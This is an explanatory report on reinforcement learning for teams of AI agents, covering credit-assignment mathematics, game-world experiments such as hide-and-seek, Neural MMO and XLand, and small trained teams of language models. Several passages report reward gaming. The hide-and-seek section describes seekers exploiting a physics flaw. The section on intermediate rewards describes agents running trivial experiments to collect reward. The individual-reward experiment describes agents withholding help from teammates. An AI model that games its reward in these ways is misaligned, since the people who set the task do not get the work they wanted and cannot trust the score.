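# Training AI agents to work in large teams on long, open-ended research

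## What is being trained and what would count as success

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. It becomes an agent when software lets it work towards a goal in steps, writing a command or a message, reading the result and then continuing. Developers now put many agents on one problem. OpenAI ran 10,000 of them on a mathematical proof, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task among subagents it creates and then combines their results. The developers hope to build a system that can take a research question nobody has answered, divide it sensibly among agents and still be following a good plan several days later.

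The term "agent team" covers two different things. In a trained team, the members, or at least the orchestrator, learned from the results of working together. A run-time team is assembled only when somebody uses the model, and its members may have had no practice at teamwork. As of early December 2026, there is no known published account of reinforcement learning with thousands of cooperating agents in a simulated research world, so the evidence must come from smaller or partial cases. Judging these cases requires a few technical concepts, most of which concern the problem that one score for a large team gives each member very little information about its own contribution.

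### A team, its environment and its score

Suppose four agents receive a program that trains an image classifier, a few graphics processors and 48 hours. Their task is to change the learning algorithm so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on images that weren't used to train it. The environment is everything the agents interact with: the program, the processors, the tools for editing and running code, the message channel and the rule that computes the score. For any one agent, the environment also includes the other three. An episode is one complete 48-hour attempt. The reward is the score at the end of the episode, which here is the fall in the classifier's error rate in percentage points.

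*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of set-up with the older practice of training chatbots on human preferences, where an episode was one prompt and one answer, followed by a score. An agent's episode has many steps, and the agent sees only part of the state of the world. Each of the four agents sees its own terminal and the messages it has opened, but not the half-finished experiment on a teammate's machine. Some of an agent's actions are plain text, which doesn't change the environment, and others are commands that fetch information or change something. Reward may come only at the end, or in small amounts for progress along the way.

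Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that the actions in high-scoring episodes become more probable. The method is attractive for research because it needs only a way to score attempts, not a correct solution, and nobody has a correct solution to the classifier task. But because the task is open-ended, a gain of two points can't be interpreted without something to compare it with.

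### Learning from a group of attempts

The usual comparison in work on language-model teams is with other attempts at the same task. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that became popular after the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success with it, the model attempts one task several times, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

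If four attempts cut the error rate by 2, 4, 4 and 6 points, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the actions in the best attempt somewhat more likely and those in the worst somewhat less likely, while the two middle attempts produce no update. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares scores with the predictions of a critic, a second network that is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO avoids the extra computation a critic requires, though Zhang and colleagues warn that its estimates can be noisy. GRPO also provides no training signal when every attempt in a group scores the same. If all eight attempts in a group fail, for example, every advantage is zero, which is a real handicap on research problems where almost every attempt fails.

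In *s^3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to team training by comparing whole teams with each other. For each problem, they ran eight independent attempts by a team of four copies of a small model, and assigned each team's advantage to every token its members wrote. A team succeeded if at least one member reached the right answer, and its reward was then reduced by up to a quarter for the tokens it had used. Failing teams received no token penalty, because that would have taught them to give up early.

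This is a shared reward. It is crude because it makes a bad message more likely when the team wins and an excellent one less likely when the team loses. These errors cancel out over enough episodes, and the number needed depends on the size of the team.

### One score, many agents

If the team's score is S = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, where Xᵢ is agent i's contribution, and the contributions are independent with the same variance σ², then the covariance of one contribution with the total is σ², and the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. The correlation between one agent's contribution and the team's score is therefore σ² ÷ (σ × σ√n), or 1/√n.

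A correlation estimated from m episodes has a standard error of roughly 1/√m. For a true correlation of 1/√n to be two standard errors above zero, m must be about 4n, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the team size, n.

| Agents in the team | Correlation of one agent's contribution with the score | Episodes needed to detect it (about 4n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 400 |
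| 10,000 | 0.01 | 40,000 |

With 48-hour episodes, the last row comes to 800 million agent-days, which is enough only to show that one agent's work changed the score at all.

The same pattern holds beyond this artificial example. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved that the extra variance that teammates add to an agent's learning signal grows linearly with their number. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that the batch of episodes behind each update therefore has to grow with the team to keep the error constant. They avoid this problem with up to 1,500 agents on cloud scheduling and power dispatch by using an engineering model that prescribes what an efficient system looks like, so that each agent can tell whether its action moved the system closer.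 Research has no such model. Linear growth may also be optimistic. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a small cooperative game in which every agent makes one yes-or-no choice, and shows that the chance of a learning step pointing in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

The arithmetic is less severe if all members are copies of one model, because each episode then tests a general habit in every member at once. If each of n copies decides at random whether to report its results early, the number of early reporters and the team's score both vary on the scale of √n, so the correlation between them does not shrink as the team grows. Copies can learn a general habit from a shared score in far fewer episodes than a specialist needs to learn what its own role requires, although each episode still takes n times as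 much compute as one agent's.

Scoring each agent on its own work reduces noise, but it can teach agents to withhold help their team needs. Jha and colleagues tested individual rewards on a task in which every agent held one private number and one of them had to submit the full sorted list. Teams of four succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward, but 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Sharing a number helps only the agent's teammates, so under individual rewards more and more agents waited for the others to share first, and many never sent anything. In a second task, a search through branching rooms where any agent could find the exit alone, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones.

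### The score without one member

A difference reward tries to keep the common goal while removing the noise. It is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without agent i:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the idea to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. In the additive example, the other agents' contributions cancel, so Dᵢ equals Xᵢ and the correlation rises from 1/√n to 1 for any team size.

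*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) notes that difference rewards require a separate simulation for each agent. A team of 100 needs 100 extra episodes for each one it completes, and the classifier team would need four more 48-hour runs. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), the trainer must also have either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and must choose a default action to stand in for the missing agent.

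Language models add another problem because they rarely do the same thing twice. The other agents' contributions cancel only if they stay the same when agent i is removed. If the rerun samples them again, the two totals carry independent noise, and the correlation between Xᵢ and the difference falls to 1/√(2n − 1). For 100 agents that is 0.07, which is worse than the 0.1 the shared score gave without a rerun.

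Difference rewards can also give agents too much or too little credit when they depend on each other. Suppose two agents each supply half of an improvement that works only as a whole. Removing either agent destroys the improvement, so each receives credit for all of it. If both agents instead find the same improvement separately, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that once agents interact, assigning one fixed number to each agent cannot account for the value of every possible subgroup.

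They also measured the noise directly. In the teams they trained, each agent answered a school mathematics problem, a router picked one answer, and only that answer was scored. For one of the agent roles, a signal that estimated the effect of removing the agent had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. With three agents, none of the less noisy signals improved training. With nine, agents that learned from the removal signal beat their shared-reward counterparts in 24 of 30 comparisons, and at one learning rate four of the ten shared-reward agents collapsed while none of the others did. The members never saw one another's work, so the experiment tests the effect of noise well but is only weak evidence about teamwork.

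*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps every agent in place and varies a single message. If the written record of a run contains everything that later agents read, software can go back to any message, replace it with another the agent might have written, and let the team finish from there. With four such continuations per alternative, the method's ranking of messages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference built from sixteen, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. A two-agent team trained with this method scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark than one trained with a method that gives every message in a run the same credit.

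However, a days-long project with running experiments and changing files meets this condition only if the system can restore all of them. The number of reruns needed also grows with the number of messages. Eight reruns, for example, are too few to give each of five messages two alternatives to compare.

### Where the credit can go

Credit can be assigned to more than agents and messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey of the field by the independent researcher Chenchen Zhang, distinguishes eight levels at which a training signal can attach to an orchestration trace. This trace is the full record of a team's run, including who created which subagent, what each received and sent, which tools each called and how the results were combined.

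| Level | What would receive credit in the classifier team |
|---|---|
| Team | The whole 48-hour attempt |
| Orchestrator | The decision to create a subagent for tuning the learning rate |
| Role | Everything done by whoever checks results |
| Agent | Everything one particular agent did |
| Turn | One round of reading, thinking and acting |
| Message | The warning that a test set had leaked into the training data |
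| Tool call | One run of the training program |
| Token | One word fragment in any of these |

Research has covered these levels very unevenly. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, the finest level covered is the agent in 23, the role in ten and the orchestrator in eight. Two cover single messages, and only one of those, the method of Chen and colleagues, estimates what would have happened if the message had been different.

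Assigning credit to the orchestrator's decisions is also difficult. When the orchestrator creates a subagent and the team succeeds, ordinary training data doesn't show what would have happened if it had carried on alone, so we can't tell whether the subagent was necessary. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. This is a serious gap for open-ended research, where there is no correct answer to show that the work is finished.

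### Long tasks and changing teammates

Credit is also hard to assign within a single agent's two-day run. If T steps contribute equally and independently to the final score, each step's correlation with the score is 1/√T. In a team of n agents taking T steps each, it is 1/√(nT). For a hundred agents taking a hundred steps each, that is 0.01, the same as for each agent's contribution in a team of 10,000. Real steps depend on each other, which can make credit even harder to assign. A bad choice of data in the second hour may spoil 40 hours of competent work, and the low score then counts against all of it. Zhang and colleagues call assigning credit over long chains of tool calls "largely unsolved".

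Rewards for intermediate progress let agents be scored sooner after they act, but also give them something else to maximise. If the classifier team is rewarded for each completed experiment, it may learn to run many trivial ones. Zhang describes a general trade-off in which adding more intermediate signals makes credit assignment easier but creates more ways to collect reward without doing the task.

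When agents learn together, each must also adapt to teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. Suppose a planning agent learns to write terse instructions for experiments because the coding agent fills the gaps well. The next update changes the coding agent, and the terse instructions stop working even though the planner is still writing them the same way. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) observes that a learner has trouble telling a teammate's experiments with new behaviour from randomness in the environment. The simplest remedy, and the most common according to Zhang, is to freeze the subagents and train only the orchestrator. The orchestrator then learns with teammates that don't change, but the subagents never get better at working in a team.

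Training all the agents at once brings back the instability, and GRPO can make it worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a failure in which agents with quite different reward distributions share a single group average, which fits none of them and makes the updates erratic.

### Four tests for the evidence

Claims about agent teams tend to run several questions together. Four tests help to pull them apart:

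1. Did anyone train the team, or only run it?
2. Did the comparison give a single agent, or separate agents, the same budget?
3. Did the team face tasks, partners or team sizes that were absent from training?
4. Does the evidence separate the effect of team training from that of a stronger model?

A good result from a team assembled at run time shows what its members could already do, but not whether practice at teamwork would improve them or whether reinforcement learning could provide that practice in large teams. Some training setups answer these questions only in part. When an orchestrator is trained with frozen subagents, only the orchestrator learns to cooperate, and a model trained alone on long tasks may plan well but has had no practice working with other agents.

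Comparisons have to account for budget because more attempts alone raise the chance of success. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, then N independent attempts solve it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 0.2, ten agents working separately find the answer 89% of the time, provided that someone can recognise it. A team must beat this "best-of-N" rate to show that communication helps.

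Studies disagree on whether teams assembled at run time outperform single agents given the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that chain several facts together when both had the same number of thinking tokens. They argue that passing work between agents can only lose information, and that teams become competitive when one agent can no longer make good use of a long context. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that two team methods, when well tuned, used computation more efficiently than single-agent methods. The two were debate between agents and mixture-of-agents, in which several models draft answers and others combine them.

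Such effects are modest, and their size depends on what the team is compared with. *PACE* (2026), an analysis of published comparisons, finds that with comparable computation, debate beats self-consistency (one model answers many times and the most common answer wins) by 1.3 percentage points, and mixture-of-agents beats it by 2.7. In another set of results it examines, teams beat a single plain answer in 42% of comparisons, but beat self-consistency in only 25%. The second figure is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the source reported only the best score for self-consistency. These results all come from short reasoning problems, where one agent can hold all the information at once. A project of several days may fall on the other side of the line Tran and Kiela draw.

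The budget for a trained team has to include training. Jha and colleagues gave their solo learners the same number of agent runs per update and the same token allowance per agent. On the room search, the lead of four communicating agents over the best of four solo-trained ones was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was about seven percentage points and was significant after correction.

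Those six agents were trained in teams of four, so this is also a small case of transfer, meaning better performance in conditions that training did not include. Transfer across team sizes is hard. If each message is sent, read and recorded correctly 95% of the time, an agent that needs one from every teammate has them all with probability 0.86 in a team of four, 0.46 in a team of 16 and 0.006 in a team of 100. On the private-number task, the trained teams kept their advantage up to 12 agents, but every method struggled at 16. The tests did not include new partners, since each agent worked with copies of itself, or new types of task. Most published work contains less evidence than this about team size, and Zhang lists generalisation across team sizes as an open problem.

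The remaining risk is confusing a better team with a better model. *WybeCoder* (2026) compares agents that work through a whole problem in sequence with a run-time team that divides it into subgoals. Both write code that comes with a machine-checked proof. Dividing the problem worked clearly better with Google's Gemini 3 but worse with GPT-5 and two Claude models. The same organisation can therefore help one model and hinder another. When a developer releases a new model and a new team together, an improvement could come from either or both.

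Separating gains in teamwork from gains in individual skill requires training the same starting model both alone and in a team, and also testing a team with part of its teamwork, such as messaging, disabled. Jha and colleagues did both. When they trained teams on the room-search task without messages, the success rate of four-agent teams fell by 19 percentage points, and the agents' searches overlapped nearly twice as much. The experiment covered two artificial tasks and models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with one training run for each condition.

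## Populations of agents trained in game worlds

Before language-model agents existed, researchers hoped that agents would learn general skills from one another. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind put small neural networks into simulated worlds, gave them simple goals and studied how the presence of other agents affected what they learned. They drew on evolution, in which an improvement in one species creates a new problem for its rivals. Competing agents can similarly set each other harder and harder tasks without a person designing them. Researchers call this an autocurriculum.

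### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a play area with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider received +1 for every step in which no seeker could see any hider, and −1 for every step in which a seeker could see at least one. The seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. No part of the reward concerned boxes or ramps.

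The agents on each team shared a reward. All the agents ran copies of one network and learned at the same time, each acting only on what it could see. The critic, however, had access to the whole play area during training. When the researchers restricted the critic to an agent's own view, agents trained with the same amount of computation did not get past the third of the six strategies that otherwise emerged.

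At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls, lock them and shelter inside. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. After only another 10 million episodes, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing on top of it and riding it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before they built.

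An agent could ride a box because the simulator let it propel itself whether or not it was on the ground, and the box it was gripping moved with it. The scoring rule was sound, but the physics had a flaw that nobody had noticed and that enough episodes were bound to expose.

The role of teamwork in this is less clear than it looks in the videos. Hiders did divide the work, often fetching a box each, and teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a lone hider. But each hider in those teams locked on average only 63% and 45% as many boxes as the lone hider, perhaps partly because larger teams ran out of boxes. An appendix also reports that all six strategies appeared with one hider and one seeker, as long as the walls varied. Team size did matter without walls, where training with varied teams of one to three agents reached four stages and training with one agent per side reached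 two. Competition and varied surroundings seem to have driven the sequence more than cooperation did.

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful for other tasks, the researchers continued training them on five separate tasks with the same controls and objects. They compared the agents with untrained networks and with networks that had first learned to explore through a reward for reaching rarely visited situations.

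| Test | Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
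| Object counting | Watch six boxes pass behind a wall and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as an untrained network, but slower to reach it |

The last result is surprising because the hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but that the building skill was too entangled with the original game to transfer. A further comparison fits this explanation. On the two building tasks, networks from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as networks from later stages. On the lock-and-return task, which depends on memory and navigation, performance rose with every stage and ended 20% higher.

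None of the five tests included a teammate, so they did not measure whether cooperation transferred. The closest evidence is that the trained agents could also play with slightly more hiders, boxes or ramps than in training.

### Neural MMO and the effect of larger populations

Hide-and-seek never had more than six agents. In the same year, in *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a world for over a hundred, modelled on massively multiplayer online games. In this persistent world, agents entered one at a time at the edge of the map and lived until they starved or another agent killed them, and newcomers took their place. Each began with 32 units of food and 32 of water and lost one of each per step. A forest tile that an agent had eaten bare had a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step, so it took 40 steps on average to regrow, and food became scarce when the map was crowded.

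Each agent's only reward was one point for each step it stayed alive. The agents learned together but were not a team, because none of them gained from another's success.

Average lifetime is a poor measure of skill in such a world, since skilled neighbours make survival harder. Suarez and colleagues solved this by borrowing a practice from commercial games, where operators sometimes merge the players of two servers. They trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, put two populations at a time into one world and compared how long each side lived. Agents from the larger population lived longer every time. But the larger populations also had more networks, because every 16 agents shared one, so the largest population had eight and the smallest had one. When the researchers varied the two numbers separately on a fixed map, more agents led to wider exploration, and more networks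 led the agents sharing each network to settle in their own region.

A second version raised the limit to 1,024 agents and added skills, equipment and computer-controlled characters. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) trained populations of up to 4, 32 and 256 agents for one day each. Agents from the smallest population foraged only around their starting point, and many starved when the researchers put them in a crowded world. Those from larger populations learned to search the whole map. In another experiment, agents that received no reward except a penalty for dying learned to forage, then to fight, and then to target characters that carried armour and didn't fight back.

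Results were less encouraging in the full-size world, where training was unstable and continuing it made the agents worse. On the large maps, a hand-written foraging program survived for an average of 3,224 steps among copies of itself, while trained foragers lasted 356. Fighters trained on the small maps even outlived those trained on the large ones, by 73 steps to 57. Part of the problem was engineering, since the researchers later stabilised the training enough for a trained fighter to overtake the hand-written combat program in mixed tournaments.

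Teamwork was harder still. In one experiment, 128 agents formed teams of four with a shared reward. They did not learn significantly until the researchers prevented attacks on teammates and added a reward for attacking everyone else. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs, which Suarez and colleagues call "not a particularly compelling or sophisticated strategy". They left cooperation among many teams as an open problem. As an example of what they hoped to see, they described a team that spends hours training its combat skills together, defeats stronger and stronger characters to win better armour, and then wears down its rivals by attacking stragglers.

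Later versions of Neural MMO returned to the problem of long-term cooperation but did not solve it. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a competition with 16 teams of eight on one map. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) postponed its planned tasks for whole teams, citing the practical limits of the available learning software. In *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024), one network learned several of the platform's smaller games in less than a day on a single graphics processor. This was progress in the range of games a network could learn, but not in long-term cooperation.

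### XLand and the automatic choice of tasks

In hide-and-seek and Neural MMO, the rivals improved while the rules stayed the same. DeepMind's XLand also varied the rules. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defined a task as a combination of a 3D world, a goal for each of up to three players, and the other players' behaviour. Software built the worlds from floor tiles, ramps and coloured objects. It built the goals from simple statements, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid", joined by "and" and "or". Each player saw its own goal but not the others'. An episode had 900 steps, about two minutes of play, and a player scored one point for each step in which its goal was true.

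Because every goal was a logical statement about the scene, the simulator could score any game the software generated. Each goal combined up to nine statements from a set of about 200, which allowed more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. At any given moment, most of these games are useless for training an agent, because the agent either never scores or already plays them as well as it can.

XLand therefore tested each proposed task before using it. The current agent played it ten times, and so did a control that chose its actions at random. The task went into training only if it met three conditions:

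1. The agent rarely achieved a high score, so there was still something to learn.
2. The agent usually beat the random control by some margin, so its actions made a difference.
3. The random control scored poorly, so the task wasn't trivial.

With one possible group of settings, for example, the system rejects a task if, in any of its ten attempts, the agent scores above 450 or fails to beat the control by at least two points.

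The right thresholds change as an agent improves, so the researchers let the system adjust them too. Several agents trained side by side with different thresholds. When one was clearly better than another across a range of tasks, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and altered the copy's thresholds a little. This process ran for five generations, and the best agent of each generation became a teacher and a fellow player for the next. Over time, the system selected tasks with stronger opponents and fewer alternative ways to score, although the researchers hadn't scheduled either change.

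DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that task selection mattered more in the later generations than anything else tested. Without it, the agents' score at the tenth percentile of tasks, a measure of how they do on their weaker ones, fell by about 65%. Replacing the evolving population with fixed configurations lowered the score by about 20%. Each agent in the last generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, which made 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of play at the game's normal speed.

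XLand used multiplayer games but trained each agent individually, so no team learned from a joint result. The agent's partners and opponents had stopped learning, and most were the best agents of earlier generations. It had to cope with these players, some of which might share its goal.

The tests used 11,746 tasks whose games and worlds did not appear in training. The final agent scored at least once in 95% of them. The rest were impossible even for a person. Some, for example, required an unwilling opponent to pick something up. Scoring once is a low bar, since a single point out of a possible 900 was enough to count. A stricter measure compared the agent with the best mixture of previously trained agents on each game. The agent reached 82% of that standard at the tenth percentile and 112% at the median, with the largest gains in competitive games. On 42 tasks that people had designed by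 hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, it averaged 585 points.

The agent's failures on the hand-designed tasks are more informative about its planning. It fell into a chasm it should have bridged and stayed there, because no training world had contained a pit without an exit. It could sometimes improvise a ramp to reach a higher floor, but failed when it needed several ramps in succession. In a third task, the agent had to get another player onto a certain floor. That player followed the agent around, so the agent only had to walk there itself, but it never discovered this because it never tested how the other player would react to it.

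Stooke and colleagues found that half an hour of further training raised their broadly trained agents' average score on a selection of the hand-designed tasks from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, compared with 9% for agents trained from scratch. This is good evidence that broad training makes related games quicker to learn. Their evidence on cooperation is weaker. In a version of the game of chicken, agents became more cooperative during training when they played copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate less experienced partners. DeepMind cautions that behaviour of this kind "often appear[s] to be accidental", even though it recurs consistently.

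In the successor, XLand 2.0, a task's rules could be partly or wholly hidden. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how an agent could try the same task several times and keep its memory between attempts, which let it work out the rules by experiment.

### Craftax and longer chains of dependence

XLand's episodes lasted two minutes. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a successful run takes tens of thousands of steps and early decisions affect much later ones. The game, Craftax-MA, is a multiplayer version of Craftax, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through nine increasingly dangerous floors. The whole simulation runs on a graphics processor, and one processor can train four agents for 250 million steps in 57 minutes.

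The game is still hard to learn, even though it runs fast. The researchers trained each team for a billion steps with a multi-agent version of PPO whose critic sees the whole game, as in hide-and-seek. No team size, up to the maximum of four agents, earned 15% of the available reward. Under a shared reward, the score per agent fell as the team grew. It fell less when each agent received only its own reward, as would be expected if part of the problem was the noise that teammates add to a shared reward. Crowding also contributed, because agents in larger teams collected less food, water and stone even with individual rewards.

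In a companion game, Craftax-Coop, three agents depend on each other by design. Only the Miner can make pickaxes, only the Forager can hunt and draw water, and only the Warrior can make the better swords, which require the Miner's stone. Agents can request resources from any distance and give them to each other. Of the three methods Al Omari and colleagues tried, the one with the all-seeing critic traded the most and made the most stone swords. It also had the lowest total score, slightly below agents that learned independently, so visible cooperation appears to be a poor measure of how well a team performs.

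Most of the trained agents died of hunger or thirst. The benefit of fetching water comes many steps later, and the learning method failed to link it to the action. Scores rose noticeably when the researchers rewarded agents 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and deducted 0.1 for each unit lost. This shows that the delay was an obstacle, but the fix depended on people already knowing what the agents were neglecting. Extending training from one billion steps to five billion added only 2% of the maximum reward, and fewer than 2% of episodes reached the third floor.

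Researchers have since put language models into worlds of this type. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) gives them roles, messages and private notes, and some actions succeed only if two or three agents take them at the same time. *COOP²* (2026) reports on run-time teams in a multi-agent version of Crafter, the simpler game that inspired Craftax. Three GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 147 points when they worked individually and 39 under central leadership. Each condition had only five runs, and the standard deviation was 142 when agents worked individually, so the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, too small to conclude that central leadership lowered scores.

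### Why the skills stayed in the games

These agents could apply what they learned to new maps, new arrangements of objects and, in XLand, new goals made from familiar parts. Nobody tested whether agents that had learned to cooperate in one kind of world would cooperate in another. Transferring to research would have been far harder, partly because these agents had no language. A hider couldn't tell a teammate which ramp it was about to lock, and the closest any of the trained agents came to conversation was requesting wood or water in Craftax-Coop. Later work adds language by training language models on board and card games, though the rules of play are still fixed.

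The agents also chose from a short list of actions. Neural MMO's first version offered five movements and three attacks, and Craftax has 53 actions. A researcher's next step may be an experiment that nobody has described before, so it can't be on a list written in advance.

Most importantly, the simulator could calculate the score with almost no compute. The positions of the players and the walls determine whether a seeker can see a hider, whereas the importance of a scientific result isn't stored anywhere. Such efficient scoring also made an enormous amount of practice possible. One hide-and-seek run completed 132 million episodes in 34 hours, or about 1,080 a second.

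XLand's method of choosing tasks looks the easiest to reuse because it needs only scores, but it also depends on trial runs that take little time and compute. For the four agents with 48 hours to improve an image classifier, ten trial runs, one after another, would take 20 days for each proposed task, including those the system then rejected. A control that typed random characters would almost never score, so it could no longer expose trivial tasks.

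## Small teams of language models trained together

Unlike the agents in hide-and-seek or XLand, language models can read the rules of a task, reason about a partner's intentions and say what they are about to do. Since 2025, researchers have trained small groups of language models together on tasks that mostly take a few turns and have a clear result. Some of these experiments also tested whether practice with partners on one kind of task makes a team better at another, which nobody tested in the game worlds.

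### Three games for two players

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, ran the most direct test. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with four billion parameters, by having it play with copies of itself. All the copies share the same weights, so every update changes a player and its partner or opponent at once. The model trained on three games:

- **Tic-Tac-Toe**, in which both players see the whole board.
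- **Kuhn Poker**, which has a deck of three cards. Each player puts one chip in the pot, receives one card and can then bet one more chip or pass.
- **Mini Hanabi**, a cooperative game with eight cards in two colours. The players must play a 1 and then a 2 of each colour, but each sees only the other's hand. A player can spend one of three shared tokens to tell the partner which cards have a certain colour or number.

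Of the three games, only Mini Hanabi involves teamwork. Both players receive a point for each card that either plays correctly, up to four points, and they lose all their points after three mistakes. In the other two games, one player's gain is the other's loss.

Yuan and colleagues added two small rewards to the results of the games, one for format and one for length. A move in the right format earned 0.05 points, while an invalid one lost 10 points and ended the game. Shorter answers scored slightly higher. When they trained a model on Tic-Tac-Toe without the length reward, the share of Mini Hanabi games it lost by writing too much rose from 9.6% to 20.4%, and its score fell by about a quarter.

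They trained a specialist model on each game and a generalist on all three. Each model received 200 updates on a server with eight graphics processors.

### Credit for each turn and each role

Plain GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage. Yuan and colleagues changed GRPO in two ways, neither of which needs a critic or reruns.

The first is to calculate a separate advantage for each turn by adding up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtracting the mean of all such sums in the group. Suppose a player takes three turns in each of two Mini Hanabi games. In game A, the team scores after turns 1 and 3, and in game B only after turn 1. The six sums have a mean of 0.83.

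| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A: points scored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Game A: points from this turn onwards | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Game A: advantage | +1.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Game B: points scored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Game B: points from this turn onwards | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Game B: advantage | +0.17 | −0.83 | −0.83 |

Plain GRPO would give every turn in game A an advantage of +1 and every turn in game B an advantage of −1, so it would discourage the correct opening play in game B. An existing variant of GRPO also scores steps separately, but it normalises each reward before adding them up, so that opening play would still receive −1. Adding the rewards first and then normalising the total gives the play a small positive advantage.

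The method is still crude. Turn 2 of game A scored nothing but gets as much credit as turn 3, because the calculation doesn't distinguish a turn that prepared a later point from one that merely came before it. Early turns also tend to get more credit than late ones, since more points lie ahead of them. The change divides credit over time but not between team members. Both players receive every point, so a good hint and a lucky guess by the partner get the same credit.

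The second change is to compare each player's score only with scores from the same role. The first player in Tic-Tac-Toe has an advantage, so suppose it wins three games out of four and draws the other. Its scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the second player's are −1, −1, −1 and 0. The mean of all eight scores is zero, so neither player would learn anything from the draw. With separate means of 0.75 and −0.75, the draw is below average for the first player and counts as −0.75, while it is above average for the second and counts as +0.75.

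Yuan and colleagues also trained models without each of these changes. The Tic-Tac-Toe specialist's score on Mini Hanabi fell from 50 to 35 without turn-level advantages and to 44 without separate roles, on a scale where 100 is perfect play. The Mini Hanabi specialist lost only two or three points on its own game in either case. The researchers expected separate roles to matter little there, because both players have similar results. But the poker specialist did better without turn-level advantages when it moved first at Kuhn Poker, scoring 92 instead of 79.

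### Three unseen games

For each training game, the researchers chose a harder, related game that the model had not practised. Connect Four has a larger board than Tic-Tac-Toe, Leduc Hold'em adds a second round of betting to a simple form of poker, and Simple Hanabi has three colours and five-card hands. The generalist improved on all three, measured on the same 100-point scale, where zero is the worst performance observed.

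| Unseen game | Untrained model | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 25.9 | 54.6 |
| Simple Hanabi | 13.9 | 36.8 |

The largest gain was 28.7 points on Leduc Hold'em, although the generalist still lost chips on average to a near-optimal opponent. On Simple Hanabi, the team's score rose from 0.8 to 2.2 out of six. Scores on Connect Four hardly changed, and the generalist's average result was equivalent to losing four out of five games against a weak search program.

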